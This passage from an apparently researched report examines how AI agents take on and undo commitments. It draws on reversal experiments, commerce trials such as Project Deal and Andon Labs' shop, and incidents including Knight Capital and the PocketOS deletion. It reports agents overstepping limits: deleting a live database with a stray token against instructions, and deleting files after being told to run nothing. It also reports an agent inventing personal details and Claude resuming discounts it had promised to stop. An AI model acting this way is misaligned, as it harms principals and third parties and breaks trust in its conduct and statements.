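| None needed, because the agent knew from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 0 | 18.0 | 77 |
| Return to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 27.6 | 137 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 3.44 | 30.2 | 117 |
| Carry on with the new request, undoing nothing | 2.78 | 0 | 0 | 28.2 | 137 |
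| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 | 0 | 22.9 | 110 |

A restart discarded 14.6 times as many steps as the rule did, with no clear difference in quality. The rule reduced the total number of steps by only 9 per cent, so the agent was not much faster, and it used 17 per cent more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes).

The number of undo and repair actions, which fell from 3.44 to 0.78, is the more useful figure for a principal who has to pay cancellation fees. But a free cancellation and a $200 one count equally toward this number.

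The timing of the user's change probably favoured the rule. In the run that Zhai and colleagues describe in detail, the agent had taken nine steps, and the new request conflicted with the ninth, so the rule discarded one step and a restart discarded nine. The low average suggests that most runs were similar. If the user had waited until step 14, the rule would have discarded six steps and a restart 14, only about 2.3 times as many. The rule's advantage shrinks as the agent takes more steps that depend on the conflicting one.

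Results were also weaker for cancellations, where the user dropped a requirement. Returning to the earliest conflict scored 2.94, barely above the 2.80 for carrying on without undoing anything, while restarting scored 3.46. An agent that knew about the change from the start scored 4.94. DeepSeek-V3 dates from 2024, and a current model might do better with any of these approaches.

### SagaLLM and STRATUS

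Chang and Geng's software, SagaLLM, stores the information needed for a cancellation outside the language model. This information includes confirmation numbers, deadlines and the reasons for each booking. Separate checkers compare every new plan with the saved requirements.

The experiments, from March 2025, tested this checking more than cancellation. In one, a family is preparing Thanksgiving dinner when the father's plane is delayed by three hours. Claude 3.7, working alone, produced a new schedule that left the turkey in the oven with nobody at home and allowed 30 minutes for a one-hour drive. Chang and Geng report that SagaLLM met such requirements better. But the problems involved timetables, so they give little evidence of what happens when a hotel refuses a refund.

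STRATUS uses a related method to repair faults in computer systems. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the software makes repairs in batches, lists every action and measures how severe the fault is. If a batch makes matters worse, a separate undo agent reverses the listed actions, going back to the last saved state. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, treats this guarantee against making things worse as a form of rollback.

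The method suits cases where the operator controls the system and can save its state. It could restore a server's settings after a bad repair, but it couldn't undo a contract that a supplier has already acted on.

### Paying twice after a restart

Running a saga requires tracking which steps went through, and a crash can leave that unclear. Suppose an agent sends the $900 for the outbound flight, and its server restarts before the airline's confirmation arrives. The log shows an attempted payment and no result, as it would if the payment had never been sent. If the agent pays again, the traveller may be charged $1,800, but if it doesn't, the traveller may have no ticket.

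The proof about identical readings applies here too. The agent cannot work out from the log alone which of the two happened, so it has to check with the airline or the bank.

*Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026) lists ways an agent that manages a communications network can fail while the service still looks healthy, such as repeating an external action or applying only part of a change. The paper proposes storing, for each service, the facts needed for recovery. It presents a design and a plan for testing it, so it does not estimate how often agents repeat payments.

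Payment systems commonly use a unique reference to guard against duplicate payments. The payer attaches the same reference to both attempts, and the recipient's system recognises the second as a repeat. The reference has to come from the order and survive the restart, or the second payment will look like a separate purchase. Compensating actions such as refunds need the same protection, because a shop's agent that restarts halfway through a refund may send the money twice.

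### Commitments that build up over months

None of these tests runs long enough to show how a commitment changes over time. In the reservation test, an agent handled one message and made at most 12 calls to its language model. In the test of promises, the agent wrote a single reply. A StreamBench task ends after a few dozen steps, and its free cancellations never expire.

The methods also assess actions one at a time. Kang and colleagues built a gate that blocks an agent's action unless the software can find a way to undo it. The gate scores each undo step φ from 0 to 1, and a sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

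φ(sequence) = min φ(step)

The gate's threshold is 0.8, so a booking that forfeits 15 per cent of its price on cancellation can pass with a score of 0.85. A sequence of a hundred such bookings also scores 0.85. If each booking costs $1,000, a possible loss of $15,000 gets the same score as one of $150.

The gate had mixed effects even on single tasks. In simulated customer service, it raised the average task score in 8 of 18 combinations of model and type of business. For gpt-oss-120b in retail, the score fell from 0.455 to 0.213, perhaps because the gate blocked changes that customers wanted. These scores measure completed tasks, not harm prevented.

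Ding and colleagues propose a protocol closer to what long-running agents need. It gives an agent a series of events and scores both whether its answers are right and whether its stored records can be corrected and recovered. They have only piloted it, and it focuses on records rather than the cost of leaving commitments. The fleet simulation did add up those costs, but it generated purchases from fixed probabilities, not from a language model's decisions.

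A fuller test could put the daily software contracts into a simulated office with its own calendar. After 100 working days, the tester would tell the agent to end every contract it could and report the remaining debt, then check its cancellations and report against which contracts could be ended and how much was still owed. Repeating the test with part of the log missing, or with the instruction given a week late, would show how much more the principal would have to pay in each case.

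## Trials and usage data from agents that act for real people

For a week in December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for real money. Such trials are rare, but a few organisations have published accounts of what their agents bought, sold and promised. Anthropic has also estimated how often agents take actions that look irreversible.

### A week of trading between colleagues

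Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that ran on the company's Slack. Each participant spent less than ten minutes telling Claude, Anthropic's AI model, what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices, then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals without asking the participants for approval, and the participants could not step in. Anthropic says it does not think agents should work this way outside an experiment.

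Four copies of the market ran at the same time. Every agent in Runs A and D used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In Runs B and C, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Anthropic honoured only the deals from Run A, and told participants which run was real only after they had answered a survey about all four.

The agents made 782 deals across the four markets. Only the 186 deals in Run A were binding, and they were worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each.

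When the participants then met to exchange the goods, one found that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had inferred his taste well but apparently lacked information about his belongings, much as a purchasing agent may lack information about other contracts its principal has signed.

### What the stronger model gained

People represented by Opus in the mixed markets completed about two more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, each about a fifth of the median price of $12. For example, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic notes that its estimates of these price differences may be too high, because Opus may have found better opportunities to trade.

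Participants mostly didn't notice a difference between the two models' deals. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave deals by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. That split could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real preference.

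A difference of $2.45 is hard to notice in one purchase. Over a hundred purchases it adds up to $245, yet a principal who checked each price separately might find every one fair.

### Why the total stayed small

The fixed budget was the main limit on what the agents could commit people to. If every agent had spent its full $100, purchases would have come to $6,900. Anthropic paid each person's budget afterwards as a gift card, plus the value of their sales and minus the value of their purchases. A participant whose agent spent all $100 on unwanted things would have lost the gift card but none of their own savings.

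The market was also closed to outsiders. A colleague who regretted selling a lamp knew who had it and could ask for it back, which is harder with a stranger. Trading stopped after a week, and most deals ended when two people exchanged an item for money, with no monthly fee, renewal date or cancellation deadline to follow.

The agents' budgets did not limit every commitment they made. One agent offered a free day with its principal's dog, and another accepted. The deal spent nothing from either budget, but it took up part of somebody's day. Both people kept the appointment. During the negotiation, one agent also invented details about moving into a new home, as if it were a person. This did no harm between colleagues arranging a dog walk, but an invented detail about goods for sale could give a buyer a legal claim.

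The participants were volunteers at Anthropic, which makes the agents, and the company did not design the market to be especially competitive. The results are good evidence that agents can complete small trades between willing colleagues, but much weaker evidence about trade with strangers, who may have reasons to mislead an agent.

### A shop with a three-year lease

In April 2026, Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna. Its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave Luna a debit card, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its only instructions were to spend less than $100,000 and make a profit, SFist (2026) reports, although the founders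 didn't expect the shop to make much money.

The lease comes to $270,000 over its full term, 2.7 times Luna's budget. People made this commitment, the largest known, before Luna made any decisions. An agent can't be a tenant, so the people or company behind Luna owe the rent, although ABC's Good Morning America describes Luna as "locked into" the lease.

According to the founders, Luna did much of the rest. It found contractors and painters, advertised for shop workers and interviewed applicants. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which cites Bloomberg, adds that Luna found the decorators through the review site Yelp, gave them instructions by phone and paid them. Luna also hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026).

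| Commitment | What people did | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Lease at $7,500 a month for three years | Signed it | Took over the shop afterwards |
| Two shop workers | Employed them through Andon Labs and guaranteed their pay | Advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants and chose between them |
| Painting and decorating | Provided the money | Found the contractors, instructed them and paid them |
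| Stock | Provided the money and the card | Chose the goods and ordered them |

A court would probably treat every row as a commitment by Andon Labs or its founders. Even when the company signs the final papers, an applicant who gets a job offer from the shop's manager may be able to rely on apparent authority.

Luna also has authority over supplier contracts, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. Luna's own post for the shop, *On Running a Real Business*, describes orders and consignment deals that no person approved in advance. (In a consignment deal, the shop pays the supplier only for goods it sells.) An agent's description of its own work is weak evidence, but this one fits what the founders say.

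bzh.life also reports that Luna applied for credit, though not what came of it. A loan would have let the agent take on debts beyond the $100,000 that the founders had set aside. Like the payment caps described earlier, a limit on spending doesn't necessarily count money that the principal will owe later.

### Candles, eggs and an empty rota

Luna's known mistakes were mostly small. It kept ordering candles, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), which draws on the New York Times. It also ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff and then put them on sale in the shop. It failed to schedule anyone for opening day, and rota errors closed the shop for several days.

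The candle orders come closest to the problem of the aggregate position. A gift shop has good reason to stock candles, so an employee who saw only one order would probably approve it. The excess is visible only on the shelves, where candles from earlier orders are still unsold.

Andon Labs had a similar experience at a café it opened in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs even though the café had no stove. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas began displaying the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

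Some of these orders were plain errors, so the agents were not always faithful in the sense used here. But their instructions were also very broad. It is much easier to tell whether an agent has followed an instruction to renew a licence than whether a fourth order of candles complies with an instruction to make a profit.

The founders told Good Morning America that Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth. The $13,000 difference matches the loss that bzh.life reports for the shop, so that figure may leave out rent and wages. Spider's Web reports that the workers earn $22 to $24 an hour. If both work 40 hours a week, wages cost about $8,000 a month, and rent and wages together cost about $510 a day.

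Luna calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. If that means $500 of sales, the money would cover almost all of the rent and wages but leave nothing for the goods.

The shop had still not made a profit by August, when Luna dismissed a worker for the first time, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Someone had to remind Luna of its own rules before the dismissal. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cited a local news report that the shop was still losing money.

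Andon Labs' employment arrangement protects workers from some of these losses. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company sort out the pay. The cost stays with the principal, so the arrangement does not reduce what the principal owes.

### What a small discount costs when everyone asks

In Project Vend, an earlier experiment, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude gave employees a 25 per cent discount even though nearly all its customers were employees. It also gave discount codes to people who asked. When a customer questioned this, Claude said it would stop offering the codes, but it offered them again within days.

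Suppose, using invented prices, that the shop buys a drink for $2.40 and sells it for $3, making 60 cents. A 25 per cent discount cuts the price to $2.25, so the shop loses 15 cents on each drink. Few managers would question a single 75-cent discount, but 400 of them cost the shop $300 and turn a $240 profit into a $60 loss.

A discount code also differs from a single price cut because customers decide how often to use it, so the shop can't know what the code will cost when it issues it. A limit on the running total would have to include the code's expected cost, or the code would need a maximum number of uses.

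Customers can also deliberately push agents for concessions. According to Slashdot, Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated the agent running a vending machine that Andon Labs had helped set up into giving away its entire stock. Later agents may be firmer. When a reporter from NBC News (2026) asked Luna for a discount on a candle, Luna refused, but one refusal is weak evidence of how it would respond to many determined customers.

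Purchases can make the damage worse. Earlier vending agents kept buying stock when already close to bankruptcy, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

### Agreements that don't yet bind anyone

Another design lets agents agree quickly but delays the commitment. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How MIT Students Taught AI Agents to Trade* (2026) describes NegotiateAI, which four MIT students built for iTradeNetwork, a company that runs a fresh-food trading platform. The system is meant for the spot market, where growers sell produce they have not already promised to a retailer. Negotiations there routinely use up half the produce's shelf life.

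NegotiateAI first compares what a seller offers and a buyer wants on price, quantity, timing, location and quality. If their requirements overlap, it opens a negotiation between their agents, which work within hard-coded limits. When two agents reach a deal, another agent, the Orchestrator, estimates the deal's value and compares it with the other negotiations in progress. A human supervisor then sees the deals the Orchestrator has approved and can accept, change or reject them.

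In 182,812 simulations, the agents reached agreement more than 90 per cent of the time, and the Orchestrator approved 56 per cent of those agreements. At those rates, 1,000 negotiations would produce at least 900 agreements, of which at least 500 would go to the supervisor. As of August 2026, a pilot with real buyers and sellers was still to come. This account comes from a partner in the course for which the students built the system.

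The approval rate is low by design, because the Orchestrator looks for the best deal available instead of taking the first one. It could drop 44 per cent of the agreements because none of them was binding yet. If the agents had been able to bind their principals immediately, getting out of those deals would have required paying or persuading the other side.

But waiting works best if the other side waits too. Suppose a grower has an offer of $10,000 for a load of strawberries, and there is an 80 per cent chance that another buyer will pay $11,000. If the first buyer keeps the offer open, waiting is worth $10,800 on average. If the first buyer leaves and there are no buyers besides these two, waiting is worth only $8,800 on average.

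The final human check could also become a bottleneck. The whole process takes 22 seconds, so ten negotiations running continuously would produce about 14 deals a minute for the supervisor to check. In the approval-screen experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers took about 16 seconds per request even with the shortest description, or fewer than four requests a minute. The supervisor would have to skim, bring in colleagues or let deals wait.

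The Orchestrator compares negotiations with each other, so it takes more into account than an approver that checks each step separately. But the published description mentions no cap on the total of the deals it approves. A buyer could therefore end up with more strawberries than it can sell, even if it got the best available price on every load.

### How often an action looks irreversible

These trials cover only a few agents, but usage records cover thousands of customers. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), researchers had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by developers' agents through the company's public interface. Only 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. About 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, though Claude tended to overestimate human involvement.

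If each step has a probability *p* of being irreversible, the chance of at least one such action in *n* steps is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table uses *p* = 0.008.

| Steps | Chance of at least one irreversible action | Average number of irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 0.08 |
| 50 | 33% | 0.4 |
| 100 | 55% | 0.8 |
| 500 | 98% | 4 |

The chance exceeds one half at 87 steps. But the formula assumes that steps are independent and all have the same probability, which is unlikely. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where an agent may edit files for hours without contacting anyone, while an agent that answers customers may send an email at almost every step.

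Clustering can change the result greatly. Suppose one agent in fifty takes irreversible actions at 40 per cent of its steps and the rest never take any. The overall share is still 0.8 per cent, but only about 2 per cent of agents would take an irreversible action in 100 steps, compared with 55 per cent under the formula. The average is 0.8 irreversible actions per 100 steps in both cases. This average is the safer figure for a firm that runs many agents because it does not assume independence.

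The 0.8 per cent figure also doesn't match the classes used here. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which Zhai and colleagues would call compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. A contract with a 14-day exit window may look reversible when signed. All hundred software contracts in the earlier example could have passed as reversible, although the firm could no longer leave 90 of them by the end. The figure also counts an email that confirms a meeting the same as one that promises a refund.

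### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve all its actions automatically about 20 per cent of the time, while users with around 750 sessions did so more than 40 per cent of the time.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

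The change matters because an interruption comes after the agent has done at least some of the work. It can stop the next step but can't recall a message already sent. In a sample of interruptions, 5 per cent came from users who changed their requirements partway through a task, like the company that cancelled its event. Users can usually restore an earlier version of code, but an arrangement with a caterer or a customer may be harder to reverse.

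People also seem to supervise complex work less closely. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. One reason it gives is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

### Spending without a list of what is still owed

Neither the trials nor the usage data measure how many obligations are open over time. Anthropic's records from its public interface can't be linked into sequences, so they don't show whether a hundred purchases were made for a hundred principals or for one. Claude Code sessions can be linked, but they are overwhelmingly software work. In Project Deal, the exchange of goods settled nearly all obligations at once, and NegotiateAI has not yet traded with real buyers.

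Andon Labs has run its shop long enough to produce such a measure. At the end of each month, it could list the rent still due under the lease, undelivered supplier orders, unpaid invoices, any loans, and promises to customers and staff. For each one, it would need the amount, the last date to get out cheaply, and the cost of getting out later. The published figures cover money spent and earned. They show that the shop lost about $13,000 in its early weeks, but not how much it would have cost to close the shop then, when most of a $270,000 lease had yet to run.

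## Case reports of a trading failure, deleted data and an unplanned bill

Firms rarely publish the cost of leaving a whole position at once, but Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had to. On 1 August 2012, its trading software turned 212 small customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. Getting rid of the unwanted positions cost the firm over $460 million.

The software was ordinary code with fixed rules, not an AI agent, and a defect made it trade far more shares than customers had asked for. But the case is unusually well documented, and it shows how tiny steps can add up to a very large loss. The AI cases of 2026, by contrast, mostly involve a single large mistake.

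### Four million trades from 212 orders

The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's order router took each customer order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had traded the full amount. It had once used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares already traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the share counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

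In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. It reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server activated Power Peg, which kept sending small orders because it no longer had a working count. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

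Each customer order led to about 19,000 trades, which averaged about 100 shares each. The eventual loss averaged roughly $115 a trade.

Knight had some warning. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff didn't usually read emails of this type, and nobody acted on these before the market opened at 9.30.

Knight's engineers made things worse in one attempt at repair, when they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This would normally be a safe way to undo a bad update, but those servers also still had Power Peg, so they began to repeat orders as the eighth server did.

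### Getting out of the shares

When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which it would have to buy back. The net position was $350 million, so a limit on that figure would have missed most of the problem. A general rise in the market would have helped one side and hurt the other, but Knight still had to close its positions in all 154 stocks.

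Knight's own trading had moved the prices. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of trading volume while the price moved by more than 5 per cent. In 37 of those, it accounted for more than half, and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. Popper (2012) explained in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* that Knight's buying had pushed many prices up, and that it appeared to lose money when it sold the shares back at lower prices. The loss was about 7 per cent of the two positions combined.

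Cancelling the trades would have been far cheaper. But the exchange cancelled trades in only six of the roughly 148 stocks then thought to be affected, according to IEEE Spectrum's *“Technology Issue” Roils Stock Market*; the SEC later counted 154. Knight asked the SEC over the following weekend for relief from the remaining trades but did not get it, according to an Associated Press report in Lincoln Daily News (2012). Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, said he respected the decision but would have liked more flexibility, because "by any definition this was an error".

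The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, defended the refusal because she saw no good reason to spread the losses from Knight's technology mistakes across the market, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. Under the rules described in that article, whether a trade is "clearly erroneous" depends on how far its price is from a reference price. After a circuit breaker pauses trading in a stock, for example, the gap must be at least 10 per cent for a share priced at $25 or less, and 3 per cent for one above $50.

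This test has the same weakness as per-step approval. It can catch one trade at an absurd price, but Knight made an absurd number of trades, most of them at prices only somewhat worse than normal. The people on the other side had made ordinary trades and had no reason to undo them.

The day after the failure, Knight put its loss at $440 million, more than its revenue of $289 million in the previous quarter. Its shares lost about three-quarters of their value in two days. A group of financial firms then rescued the company by buying new shares at $1.50 each.

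### The market access rule

A rule meant to prevent this had already been in force for a year. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It requires brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system to have controls reasonably designed to block any order that would take a customer or the broker itself over a pre-set total credit or capital limit. The controls must check each order before it is sent.

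The rule also requires brokers to check for mistakes, such as duplicate orders and orders with the wrong price or size. They must apply these checks to each order or to all orders over a short period. A broker therefore needs both a per-step check and a running-total limit.

The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains the details. The controls must cover orders that a computer generates as well as those a trader types in, and the checks must be automatic if any electronic system helps carry out a trade. The rule sets no dollar figure. Each broker chooses its own limits, but should be ready to show why it chose them and how they meaningfully restrict its exposure. A broker with several control systems must coordinate them, because they could separately approve orders that together exceed its overall limit.

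Knight had limits, but none of them could stop the router. Knight collected trades that it couldn't match to an unfilled customer order in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software connected that limit to the sending of orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so they would have passed the limit almost at once. Senior staff saw a large position building up in the account when the market opened. They couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account held trades from several sources.

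Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened, and it sent no alerts. It did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. On busy days it ran late, so its figures were inaccurate. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but these did not count orders that had been sent but not yet filled. The ledger in the simulated purchasing fleet avoids that gap by reserving part of the budget before each purchase.

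An automatic limit would probably have prevented most of the loss. At the router's average pace, a firm-wide limit of $100 million on combined positions would have stopped it after about 40 seconds. A 7 per cent loss on that amount is $7 million, and the actual loss might have been lower because a smaller position moves prices less.

Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. Knight changed the system that had failed but did not consider whether other systems could send mistaken orders. In October 2013, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule.

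Firms still struggle to choose sensible limits. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, lists failings that FINRA has found, including unreasonable capital thresholds for trading desks and limits on customers' daily totals that were also unreasonable.

The market access rule is the closest legal counterpart to the running-total limits proposed for AI agents, but it applies to very few of those agents. It covers securities, so it doesn't apply to an agent that orders flour or signs software contracts. Even when an agent trades shares through a broker, the customer's limit mainly protects the broker in case the customer can't pay. A principal who wanted to risk only $5,000 could lose much more before reaching that limit.

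### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On Friday, 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The next day, the company's founder described what happened (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

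The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a problem with login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. It looked for a way to do this and found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also be used to delete volumes. One command, which took nine seconds, deleted the live database and the backups stored in the same volume.

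Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them, so it was not acting as a faithful agent. It also seems to have been mistaken about what it was deleting. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That explanation is weak evidence of what led to the command, because a language model writes such explanations after the event.

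Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) gives a different version, in which the agent was optimising infrastructure and misread an instruction to "clean up unused resources". That would make the deletion more a misunderstanding and less an overreach. Crane mentions no such instruction in his post, and he was in a better position to know.

The deletion left rental firms without records of the customers who arrived on Saturday to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The firms had no dealings with the agent, but they had to do much of the recovery work.

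### Whether the data came back

When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not yet say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and all data added after that backup seemed to be gone.

Many accounts end with the data loss. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) describes the data from those three months as permanently lost, and Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover it. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a computer-generated entry in an AI incident monitor, records "significant data loss".

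Later statements from both companies contradict this. By 27 April, Crane had announced that Railway had recovered the data. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes his message and describes the restoration as "apparently in full". Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), states that the customer is back with all its data.

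The later accounts, which report a recovery, are more likely to be right. The reports of permanent loss closely follow Crane's first post, which he wrote before the recovery, and he had no obvious reason to announce a recovery that hadn't happened. It is less certain that every record came back, since that claim rests mainly on Railway's word. Recovering the data also couldn't undo the weekend of emergency work and disrupted rentals. Any bookings that customers had entered into the three-month-old copy would have needed merging with the recovered data.

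Railway could recover the data because it keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails. According to Abdelwahab, it makes these whether or not a customer has set up backups. The agent's command had made the customer's own backups appear unavailable, so for more than a day the customer had good reason to think the last copy was gone.

### The same deletion with and without an exit window

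Railway gave people 48 hours to undo deleting a volume on its website, but it carried out the same request immediately when a program sent it through its programming interface. Whether an agent's deletion was reversible therefore depended on which route the agent happened to use.

Another customer had run into this difference eleven days before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) described having two conflicting volumes and using the same delete command on the wrong one. The post does not mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made through the website.

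PocketOS got its data back after the same command. The forum thread doesn't show whether a disaster backup existed in the earlier case, or whether anyone looked for one. If one did exist, the employee called the loss permanent when Railway might have been able to reverse it. Crane publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which may have led to a more thorough search, although neither account proves this.

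Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to its programming interface. The delay protects against the deletion of volumes but not of data inside a database. In a later forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased tables this way asked for the same help as PocketOS. The reply was that the two situations were very different, because Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a whole volume.

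A 48-hour window also helps only if someone notices the loss in time. PocketOS noticed quickly because its business stopped. If an agent deleted a folder of old invoices, its principal might not look for them until the next tax return.

The two companies disagree about the access token. Crane wrote that every Railway token gives full control and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab lists three narrower kinds of access that already existed, but concedes that the set-up process made it easy to create a token with more access than the job needed. On either account, PocketOS had left a token in that file without knowing how much access it gave.

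### Other deletions

In a similar case in 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live database during an experiment. Replit's chief executive called this "unacceptable" and later said that the data was back, according to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*.

Crane lists several earlier incidents involving Cursor. In one, an agent deleted files and shut down running programs after the user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". In another, someone asked for help finding duplicate articles and lost a dissertation, an operating system and personal files. Crane was an angry customer collecting evidence against a supplier, and he gives few details, so his list establishes little except that others had complained before PocketOS.

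In each of these accounts, the agent appears to have made a mistake or exceeded its instructions, so the accounts are relevant to faithful agents only for what they show about recovery.

### A cloud bill of $6,531

A case from May 2026 looks more like an accumulation of small actions. An account that presented itself as an AI agent asked to join DN42, a volunteer-run hobbyist network, so that it could "create an index of the network". The agent rented servers from AWS to scan the network and ran for about a day before its operator shut it down. About an hour later, the operator emailed the network's members to report an AWS bill of $6,531.30 and ask for donations.

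The first-hand account is *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* by Lan Tian, who operates a network on DN42. Lan Tian could see the agent's messages but not its private instructions or its operator's accounts. Kelly, on the blog of the software company Waxell, notes that outsiders cannot easily check the original records. The amount of the bill is therefore based on the operator's own statement. The word "bankrupted" in the title is also based on that statement and may be a joke, since a large bill is not a bankruptcy.

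Cloud companies charge for data that leaves their servers, and members of the network deliberately wasted the agent's traffic to make the bill bigger. Some also tried to confuse the agent with false information and with traps designed to keep language models busy.

The job was also impossible to finish. One block of addresses under discussion, fd00::/8, contains 2¹²⁰ possible addresses. A scanner that tested a billion of them every second would need about 4 × 10¹⁹ years. The charges would continue for as long as the agent kept trying.

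If the whole bill built up during that day, it averaged about $272 an hour, or $4.50 a minute. Someone approving a single hour's charge might not worry about it, but at that rate a firm cap of $500 would have stopped the agent in less than two hours.

Unlike the firm with the software contracts in the earlier example, the operator could stop further charges at any time by switching off the servers, because ordinary cloud servers cost money only while the customer keeps them. The $6,531 was for what the agent had already used. If the firm told its agent to stop after 100 working days, it would still owe $852,000 for the months ahead.

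It is unclear whether the agent followed its instructions. The operator may have asked for exactly this kind of scan without expecting the cost, or the agent may have rented more servers than it was allowed to.

### Earlier choices by people

The table compares the five cases for which the record says something about both the loss and the recovery.

| Case | Was an agent faithful? | One step or many? | Was the loss recoverable? | Earlier choices that made it harder to go back |
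|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | No AI agent; the software was defective | Over four million trades | Only for trades in six stocks | Knight left old code in place, moved its counter without a test, and had no automatic firm-wide limit |
| Replit, 2025 | Apparently not | Apparently a single mistake | Yes, according to Replit | Someone gave an experimental agent access to a live database |
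| Railway customer, 13 April 2026 | No sign of an agent | One command | Railway said no | Railway's programming interface had no delay |
| PocketOS, 24 April 2026 | No | One command | Yes, according to both companies, apart from the disruption | PocketOS stored a powerful token; Railway kept backups with the data and allowed instant deletion |
| DN42, May 2026 | Unclear | Many charges over about a day | No refund reported | The operator let the agent run up cloud charges, apparently without a firm cap |

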